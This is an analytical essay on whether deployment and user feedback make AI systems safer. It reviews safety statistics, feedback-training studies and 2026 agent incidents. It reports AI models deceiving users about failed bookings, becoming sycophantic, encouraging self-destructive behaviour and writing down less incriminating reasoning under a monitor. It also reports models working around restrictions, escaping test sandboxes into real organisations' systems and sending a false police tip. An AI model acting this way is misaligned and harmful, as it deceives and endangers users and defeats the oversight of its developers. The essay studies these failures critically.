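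| Subject | Weekly users affected | Messages affected | Reduction in real conversations, from the August model | Reduction found by clinicians, from GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August and October models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50%, 97% |

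About 1,500 of every million weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI stressed that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates could change significantly.

The reductions in real conversations are the most relevant figures here, but OpenAI published only the percentages. Without the underlying rates, nobody outside the company can calculate how many bad answers people still received. The 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. Around the same time, the company began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and showing people more crisis hotlines. These changes would help make ChatGPT safer, so the 65% can't be used to measure how much the model itself improved.

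Clinicians provided the most independent check, grading more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations. Two clinicians judging the same answer agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether it was acceptable. If half the answers were unacceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the grades are informative but far from precise.

The clinicians' estimates of the improvement were also smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than its predecessor, GPT-4o. A further 65% reduction would mean that the October model gave about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found only 39% fewer in conversations about psychosis and similar problems. Both figures could be right, since the clinicians saw only hard cases. If so, the model improved less in those cases, where people most needed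 it to improve.

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, and created the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance for this update. If a company collects conversations in which its current model did badly, almost any later model will do better on them, even one that is no better on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the test conversations without looking at how the current model answered.

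Even after these deductions, ChatGPT very likely became safer in these conversations, partly because OpenAI used real conversations to understand the risks. But clinicians did much of the work by writing better answers and grading the model's attempts. A service would need about a million messages to find 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a company much smaller than OpenAI could collect that many.

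It is unclear whether the improvement lasted. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, answers that encouraged emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, and answers that reinforced delusions or mania rose from 3.5 to 5.2 per 100,000. But these rates are for the versions that reason before answering, and the October update changed the faster default model, so the increases don't prove that the improvement was lost.

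### Later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but each new set is difficult to compare with the last. Williams and colleagues measured harassment in 63 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers. In April 2026 OpenAI forecast a rate of about 56 for GPT-5.5, and in July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The 86% drop across these figures in four months is weak evidence of a real decline of that size, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also predicted that Sol would produce about as much forbidden content on average as GPT-5.5, and it acknowledged significant changes to the simulation.

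Poor answers about mental health, by contrast, appear to become more common, rising from 5 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 to a forecast of about 20 for Sol. Yet when OpenAI measured Sol and GPT-5.5 with the same simulation, Sol gave about 40% fewer of these answers. Sexual content rose by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI used a loose statistical threshold and didn't correct for the number of comparisons it made, so either change could be due to chance.

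The changes to the simulation also prevented OpenAI from fairly checking its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened. This is a loss because the method's main attraction is that anyone can compare the forecast with the result. The company said it would prioritize such checks in future.

For coding agents, OpenAI replays tasks from its own employees. It estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, though nearly always in minor ways. It also estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting data without permission or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports serious flags in 34 of 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, a fall of 53%. If we treat the two counts as independent, the margin of error runs from about 30% to 69%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

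A change in how the model reasons is harder to rule out. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. But the monitor relied on the written reasoning to detect misbehavior, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the fall may therefore reflect misbehavior that the monitor missed.

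### Why the change between versions doesn't measure the effect of use

Even with a perfect grader and a fixed set of conversations, a comparison would show only that one model behaves better than another, not why. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to work on every stage of its training, from its initial training data to the grading of its behavior during reinforcement learning. Lessons from users may have shaped some of that work, but so may laboratory research, a larger budget or tests by outside experts.

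Each new model is released after more total use than the one before, so we can't tell whether use caused a model to do better or worse than its predecessor. The 41% rise in forbidden content is therefore not evidence that use makes chatbots more dangerous.

The ChatGPT figures come from one company and cover only three changes of model. They don't show how GPT-5.4 would have behaved if half as many people had used its predecessors. A developer could test this by training two models that differ only in how many past conversations informed their training, then replaying the same new conversations with both.

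## Experiments on learning from user feedback

Researchers can test the effect of use on a small scale by giving otherwise identical systems different amounts of user feedback, feedback with more mistakes in it, or stronger training to please users. The results depend on how the feedback changes the system. A developer can use it in three ways:

1. People study the failures that users run into and repair them.
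2. Software uses reports to update a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or actions.
3. The developer trains the model on users' ratings, or on the answers that users chose to keep.

People can investigate only so many failures, but training can absorb millions of ratings at little extra cost, including those that reward something harmful.

### What complaints add to a repair

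Hospitals can repair software that drafts doctors' notes by studying its failures, as developers do with AI agents after incidents. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) searched clinicians' feedback on this software for safety problems. It found signs of such problems, but much of the feedback had nothing to do with safety. Doctors may also correct a wrong note without reporting it, so a lack of complaints doesn't mean the notes are safe.

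A complaint helps most if it contains something the developer or the model couldn't have worked out alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by putting errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests. They then asked two models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. With the complaint, the share of errors fixed rose from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one. In 1,000 real conversations, complaints raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

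The results for real conversations are less reliable. An automated judge decided whether each new answer dealt with the complaint, which favors a model that was shown the complaint. Human graders agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance. In both tests the more capable model benefited less, so ordinary complaints may become less useful as models get better at finding their own errors.

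Developers can also fail to recognize a good repair. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the inserted errors that a model had fixed only when it saw the complaint. They asked a strong model to choose between the answers written with and without the complaint. This judge picked the corrected answer 81% of the time when the smaller model had written both answers, but only 55% of the time when the larger model had. A developer who relied on this judge to approve changes would reject many good ones.

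### Filters that learn from reports

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, simulated a filter that adapts to its users' corrections. The filter is an inexpensive language model that decides whether an AI agent may do something, such as pass on private information. The researchers never retrain it. Instead, their software adds to its instructions at the end of each day:

1. A stronger model turns the day's reported mistakes into general rules, such as one that lets people with confidential jobs share public information.
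2. Where similar cases need opposite decisions, the software adds narrower rules about the boundary between them.
3. The filter receives a general rule only after enough reports have supported it.

The test for "enough" resembles the rule of three. If *s* reports support a rule and none contradict it, then

lowest plausible accuracy of the rule = 0.05^(1 ÷ (*s* + 1))

The software uses the rule if this figure is at least 0.55. Four supporting reports give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five, or about seven if one report contradicts it. This count can overstate the support for a new rule, because the software credits the rule with every report from the same day that called for the same decision, even one about a different problem.

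The researchers used two sets of privacy cases and one set of harmful requests to agents. In the privacy tests, the filter made 50 decisions a day for ten days, and the software received the correct decision for every case the filter got wrong. The researchers then scored the filter on 500 other cases. The table gives average F1 scores, which penalize both missed dangers and needless refusals and have a maximum of 1.

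| Method | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged filter | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail (updates a checklist) | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse (looks up similar past cases) | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank (uses general rules at once) | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With accurate reports, LiSA closed about four-fifths of the gap between the unchanged filter's score and a perfect score. When 20% of the reports were wrong, it still closed more than half of the gap, while ReasoningBank closed only about a fifth. LiSA's advantage came largely from waiting for evidence before using general rules. When the researchers let it use them immediately, its score with 20% of the reports wrong fell to 0.854.

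LiSA improved as reports accumulated, and it didn't need many. A filter that gets about a fifth of its decisions wrong would lead to at most about 100 reports in ten days of the privacy tests. Volume would matter more for rare faults. If a fault appears once in 100,000 uses and one affected user in 100 reports it, a developer would need about 50 million uses to get five reports.

The simulated users report every mistake, which is implausible because someone whose harmful request gets through has no reason to complain. The wrong reports are also unrealistic. Kim and colleagues made them by randomly reversing corrections of the filter's mistakes, and because the filter has only two options, a reversed correction marks the mistaken decision as right. This leaves out users who object when a system rightly refuses them, as real users do, and all of those complaints push the filter towards allowing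 more.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more realistic evidence, from a filter that the security company Sangfor sells. When staff confirm that the filter is missing a new kind of harmful request, they collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 practice cases, and the company retrains the filter on most of these and all the earlier practice cases. Between April and June 2026, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. In the six cases the paper describes in detail, it took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

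Sangfor releases an update only if it handles the new threat and does not get much worse at the old ones. Ming and colleagues kept the human check at the start partly because it makes the system harder for attackers to corrupt with false examples. Over six rounds, the filter's scores on general safety tests rose slightly or barely changed. These scores come from test cases, so they don't measure how much harm still reached Sangfor's customers, but they suggest that a filter can improve without enormous volume. The company needs only a few dozen examples of each threat, and its staff also look for new ones in research papers and security forums.

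### When users' choices become training data

Users can influence a model without rating its answers. If they publish only the answers that worked, and a developer trains its next model on text from the web, their choices affect what that model learns. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) simulates this process. The paper uses "iterative deployment" more narrowly than OpenAI does, to mean only this kind of retraining.

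Researchers gave a small model 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three categories. A program stood in for users by checking each solution and keeping only the correct ones. When a puzzle had several correct solutions, the program kept the shortest. The researchers trained the next version of the model on the solutions kept so far, then repeated the process.

In one category, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the original model solved 52 puzzles on average. The next five versions solved 110, 132, 149, 142 and 154, with most of the improvement coming in the first three rounds. Without selection, the fifth version trained on 4,017 solutions instead of 356 but solved only 79 puzzles, so choosing good examples mattered far more than having many. The researchers trained and tested on the same puzzles, so some of the gains may not carry over to new ones.

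Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this selection is a form of reinforcement learning, even though nobody defines a reward. In a standard method called REINFORCE, the developer changes the model in the direction

(1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (*R*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of answers, *R*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the change that would make that answer more likely. If the reward is 1 for every answer that users keep and 0 for every answer they discard, the discarded answers drop out of the sum. What remains is the direction of ordinary training on the kept answers, and only the size of the step differs.

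Users' reasons for keeping an answer thus become the model's reward, whether or not the developer knows them. The researchers warned that this hidden reward could conflict with a model's safety training and that biases in the selection could build up from one version to the next. Their own experiment avoided the problem because a program can check a puzzle's solution with certainty, but users have no such check for most of what they ask a chatbot.

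In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) show that a small amount of biased feedback can do damage. They trained a reward model on data from WildChat, the public collection of conversations. A reward model predicts how people will judge an answer, and a developer can use it to train a chatbot. Only 1% of the follow-up messages they sampled were positive about the previous answer, 17% were negative, and the rest expressed no clear opinion. After filtering, they had 186,000 answers with usable feedback.

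The reward model generally became more accurate with more feedback. With the amount of feedback held constant, the model did better when the feedback came from ten times as many people. This is some of the most direct evidence that a larger audience can improve training, although the results measure how well the reward model chooses between answers, not how much harm a chatbot does.

Some users had complained when a chatbot rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. When they left these uncorrected, the share of harmful requests for which the reward model preferred a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its preference for helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%, so it had mainly learned to rate refusals lower. More data from the same users wouldn't have solved this, because it would have included more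 of the same complaints.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for training a chatbot directly on raw conversations, without a reward model. The training improved scores for general alignment and for following instructions. According to the paper, however, users' replies could reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers.

### Training for approval

Some of these worries were still largely theoretical in 2024. That year, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed what could happen when a developer trains a model to win users' approval, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

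Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The model learned to tell users that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to do something self-destructive, such as abusing drugs.

In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the users responded positively to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and continued to treat everyone else properly. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

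The researchers tried two remedies. They added conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but in the booking experiment the trained model stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

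Simulated users can't show how common this would be in practice. The descriptions of the susceptible users often made their gullibility obvious, and the researchers admitted that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment is better evidence that ordinary safety tests can miss such harm than that the harm is likely.

A later experiment at Meta used real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would give an answer a heart. Users did this for about one answer in 1,000. The researchers then trained three chatbots on a combination of predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the chatbots, each of which answered at least a million requests.

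| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts at both weights. Users often react to friendly farewells with a heart, so the chatbot with the highest weight began saying goodbye when users didn't want to end the conversation. Han and colleagues claimed in their summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness.

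This experiment is the closest of those here to a dose-response test on real users, but it varied the feedback's influence rather than its amount. More hearts would have let Meta predict hearts more accurately, but the chatbot would still have been learning to get them. The researchers found a more cheerful tone and no deliberate targeting of vulnerable people. However, they mainly read samples and measured sentiment, which could easily miss harm confined to 2% of users. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where such users might well be found.

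### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several adjustments, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

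The company had several chances to catch the problem before release:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although some covered subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Trials with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
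- **Expert testers** had not been asked to look for sycophancy, but some said that the model felt slightly off.

OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update. It had trained the model on approval and then used approval to check the result. A larger trial would probably have made the mistaken release more likely, because it would have shown even more clearly that people liked the new version.

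Staff monitored the release over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may not be enough, since someone who depends on a flattering chatbot can remain satisfied for a long time. The changes OpenAI announced a few days later were more useful. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would take expert testers' impressions more seriously, try some updates on volunteers first and explain the known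 limitations of even small updates.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. It shows mathematically how training can lead a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy if the people comparing its answers slightly favor agreement. It also proposes a training constraint that would stop sycophancy from rising above its original level.

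But ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present before the models were trained on preferences between answers. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study used published training data rather than ratings from a live chatbot, so its results don't rule out that a thumbs-up button contributes to sycophancy. They do suggest that removing the button would leave most sycophancy in place.

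### When more feedback helps

Random errors in feedback tend to cancel out as ratings accumulate, but shared biases don't. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, the flattering answer wins a majority vote about 75% of the time with 11 voters, 98% of the time with 101, and practically always with 1,001. If 60% preferred the honest answer, it would win at the same rates.

Having more users therefore improves training only if they tend to dislike the answers that harm them. They probably do when they can quickly notice an error, as with code that doesn't run. They are much worse judges when they can't see the error, as with the failed flight bookings, or when they enjoy the harmful answer.

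Before training on user ratings, a developer can check whether they favor harmful answers. It could ask experts to grade, say, 1,000 answers for harm and compare the grades with the ratings. If users rated the harmful answers more highly, training on more of the same feedback would make the system worse. The developer also needs a measure independent of user ratings to decide whether to release an update. Deployment simulation can supply realistic answers to grade, but grading them by predicted user approval would repeat OpenAI's mistake.

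User ratings can help people find problems even when they work poorly as a training reward. In April 2025, users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but user feedback was also among the signals staff were monitoring when they recognized the problem two days after release.

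## Incident counts and case reports

By October 2025 the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, held 1,200 incidents involving AI. If the number recorded each year rises, it is tempting to conclude that AI is becoming more dangerous, and if it falls, that developers have learned from their mistakes. Neither conclusion follows, because a count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

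recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms that somebody records

Suppose people use chatbots three times as much as the year before, the harm rate per conversation halves, and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm. The number of reported incidents triples, although each conversation is half as risky. The count can also fall while the risk rises. If use stays the same but the harm rate rises by half and journalists become half as likely to report each harm, the count falls by a quarter.

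Undramatic failures are probably the least likely to be recorded. A wrong figure in an office report, for example, is far less likely to make the news than a robotaxi that drags a pedestrian. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures are plausible mistakes that blend in with ordinary work, though they don't estimate how common these are.

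Counts also depend on which companies publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that a language model found by searching public documents. Anthropic's safety documents supplied 21 of them and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. The gap is more likely due to Anthropic describing more of its incidents in detail than to its agents being seven times as troublesome.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor that also relies on the press. Software reads news articles, summarizes them and explains why each one describes an incident or a hazard, as in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). This saves a lot of labor, but the monitor can't include anything that journalists have missed.

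### Checking a database against official records

Such a database can rarely be tested, but driverless cars make it possible because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

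The correlation between the official count and the database was 0.123, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. The official count accounted for only about 1.5% of the monthly variation in the database. Because news takes time to appear, the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, 0.199 at a two-month shift, was still not statistically significant.

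They then used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A measure called kappa expresses the agreement as a fraction of the possible improvement on chance:

(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, so the database was almost useless for working out which phase the official record was in.

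The mismatch could have causes other than biased reporting. The state counts minor scrapes that no newspaper would cover, so the database could in principle have tracked serious crashes well and still failed this test. The database also contains only 75 driverless-car incidents from more than ten years, so chance alone would make it track the official count loosely, even if journalists had picked collisions at random. The paper gives the length of the period as 85 months when it is 74, so the exact figures may be slightly off. Whatever the cause, someone who had only the database could not have told whether collisions were rising or falling.

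Counts for the most recent months are particularly misleading. Reports of driverless-car incidents reached the database an average of 170 days after the event, so the count for the past half-year will usually rise as later reports arrive. A company that announced an improvement based on those months might be mistaking late reports for fewer incidents.

Dividing the count by miles driven didn't produce a statistically clear trend either. Abraham and colleagues concluded that experts should interpret such data using what they know about the industry. Their example assumes that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. This may be a reasonable way to spot when a company has expanded into a new city, but we can't use it to learn whether more driving makes the cars safer, because it assumes much of the answer.

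### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos, often of real people. The same researchers found 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025, with very few before 2023 and a surge after that.

No official body counts deepfakes, so the researchers estimated exposure. They added up the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub, and halved the weight of each star every two years. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake". After both adjustments, the number of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months.

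Stars are a poor measure of use, because someone who bookmarks a tool may make one fake with it or thousands. The adjusted level could have risen because people used each tool more, without any increase in harm per fake. The researchers also relied partly on judgment when they called the problem "unmitigated". Under their usual rules, the same months would have counted as "mitigated" because the trend was slightly downward, but they rejected that label because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the underlying risk.

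The more useful contrast between driverless cars and deepfake tools is in what people could do once they knew about the harm. Uber suspended all its driverless operations immediately after a fatal crash in 2018, which it could do because it controlled every car. Nobody has that control over deepfake tools, which people had copied thousands of times before any authority was ready to act. Their programmers could publish a safer version, but the old copies would still work. A developer's experience can reduce the rate of harm only if its fixes reach the systems people are using.

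Companies that control where deepfakes appear may have more influence. Abraham and colleagues found that the adjusted measure fell significantly after TikTok changed its rules in August 2020, and they saw no benefit from later international agreements and laws. That is plausible, but there were so few incidents in 2020 that the apparent effect of TikTok's rules could depend on a handful of news stories.

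### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

A good case report can explain how a failure happened, which an incident count can't. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators have logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent could use. Outsiders rarely have all three, so they mostly depend on what developers choose to publish.

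In July 2026 OpenAI described how internal use of a model revealed behavior that the company's existing tests had missed. The model could work unattended for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of people inside the company used it under supervision. Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

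The company paused access and made several changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model was doing and to step in.

Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged all the missed actions to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it said it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

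Staff learned all of this from a small, closely watched trial. A public release would have produced many more failures, but they could hardly have examined each one as carefully and could not have paused the model as easily.

The account is only weak evidence that the changes worked. OpenAI had no control group, such as similar tasks done with the old safeguards over the same weeks, and it made all the changes together, so nobody can say which ones helped. The replay measured how much the safeguards caught, not how often the model tried to misbehave. It also used failures that staff already knew about, and a monitor built in response to those failures should do well on them whether or not it would catch new ones. The check would have been more convincing if OpenAI had set some of the failures aside before designing the safeguards and replayed only those.

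Even a small trial can have irreversible effects. The model once published a result that staff had told it to post only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method and later used it. The consequences seem to have been harmless, which was partly luck.

### How long it took to notice

On July 21, the day after publishing this account, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The safeguards in the account were for the internal use of one model, whereas this failure came from a security test.

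In response, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online.

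The table gives the dates, all in 2026, for these incidents and three others that the two companies later disclosed.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organizations | April onwards | July 24 | July 27 |
| Claude model enters another organization's systems | January | August | By September 9 |
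| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare data portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Claude model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police site | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 |

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. Staff found it while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

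These searches also show how much a harm rate depends on the unit of exposure. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million records is one in 120 million. The second rate makes the models look about 2,500 times safer, mainly because most of the added records came from work much less likely to lead to a break-in.

The response to the Medicare breach was slow at almost every stage. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from government emails and text messages. Someone had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. The agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI had recorded the breach within 54 days, after reviewing billions of past runs.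 It took another 29 days to email the agency responsible, at an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the message for about 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the prime minister publicly criticized OpenAI's delay.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a model filled in a web form with a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model had been asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip took 81 days to reach the police. The site's records had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it.

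More use would probably not have shortened these delays. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in 2025, OpenAI recognized the problem within days, helped by feedback from people who could see the answers. By contrast, the two organizations that Anthropic first reached in July hadn't noticed that anyone had entered their systems, and the Philadelphia police knew nothing about the tip, so Anthropic had to find these failures in its own records.

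Outsiders found some of the failures first. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about programming, starting in mid-May. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes further sites that outside researchers identified a few days later. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported two incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" and had not discovered or disclosed for months.

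In July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious problems since restoring access to its long-running model. At that point it had apparently not yet found the Medicare breach, which had happened a month earlier. The breach may have involved a different model with weaker monitoring, so it doesn't prove that the new safeguards failed. But a company can take two months to discover a failure, so a few weeks without a known one are weak evidence that they worked.

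### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists what the company did before restarting them. It built a program that watches tests as they run and blocks a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. It moved its riskiest tests into more isolated systems. It also asked outside testers to check for internet access before every test and to tell the model explicitly what it may and may not do. After the false tip and several similar cases, the company suspended live internet access for its internal tests and said it was changing its training.

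The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI began publishing reports under a new policy. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the policy, including how the company will track, investigate and disclose unwanted behavior.

Most of these changes followed from a single disclosure and a search of old records. Anthropic had held the evidence of its April incident for about three months, and found it within two days of starting to look. Until then it had generally checked only a sample of test records after the fact. The delay therefore happened because Anthropic paid too little attention to its records, not because its systems were used too little. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI had described its own failure, which resembles the finding that heart surgeons learned more from colleagues'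 failures than from their own.

In one respect, a larger volume of work made learning harder. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating new training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Software flagged tasks that a model could complete by cheating, but a person had to decide what to do about each one, and unresolved cases accumulated. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings. Anthropic had to freeze changes to these tasks for about a month, and in that time it found faults in more than 10% of them.

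Anthropic suspected that such faults had contributed to the summer's incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks with known faults, then put it through simulations based partly on the incidents at both companies. The model behaved much worse than before the training. This is stronger evidence than any of the case reports, because Anthropic could compare the same model with and without the faulty tasks. It does not prove that the same faults caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not think they were the only cause. But if they contributed, more training of the wrong kind can make a model worse, as it did when developers trained chatbots on approval.

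### Did the same failures come back?

Similar failures happened more than once. OpenAI's agents began interfering with a wiki in May, entered the Medicare portal in June and reached Hugging Face's systems by July. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or sent forms it should not have sent. Anthropic considered these much less serious than the earlier break-ins. In most of them, the model could not finish its task and found a way around an obstacle instead of stopping. OpenAI described its long-running model's behavior in the same way.

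Repeated failures don't prove that the companies failed to learn. The false tip came five days before Anthropic began its review, and most of the cases OpenAI published date from May or June. To judge whether a fix worked, we need to compare how often the failure occurred in similar work before and after the fix, and few of these cases happened late enough for that comparison.

Anthropic attributed the summer's break-ins partly to two weaknesses in its models. They reinterpreted evidence to fit their existing conclusions, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both weaknesses in safety documents for earlier models, but recognizing them had not been enough to fix them.

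The three incidents from July are weak evidence of improvement between models. The oldest model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic rightly warned that this was not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks, and with only one incident each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

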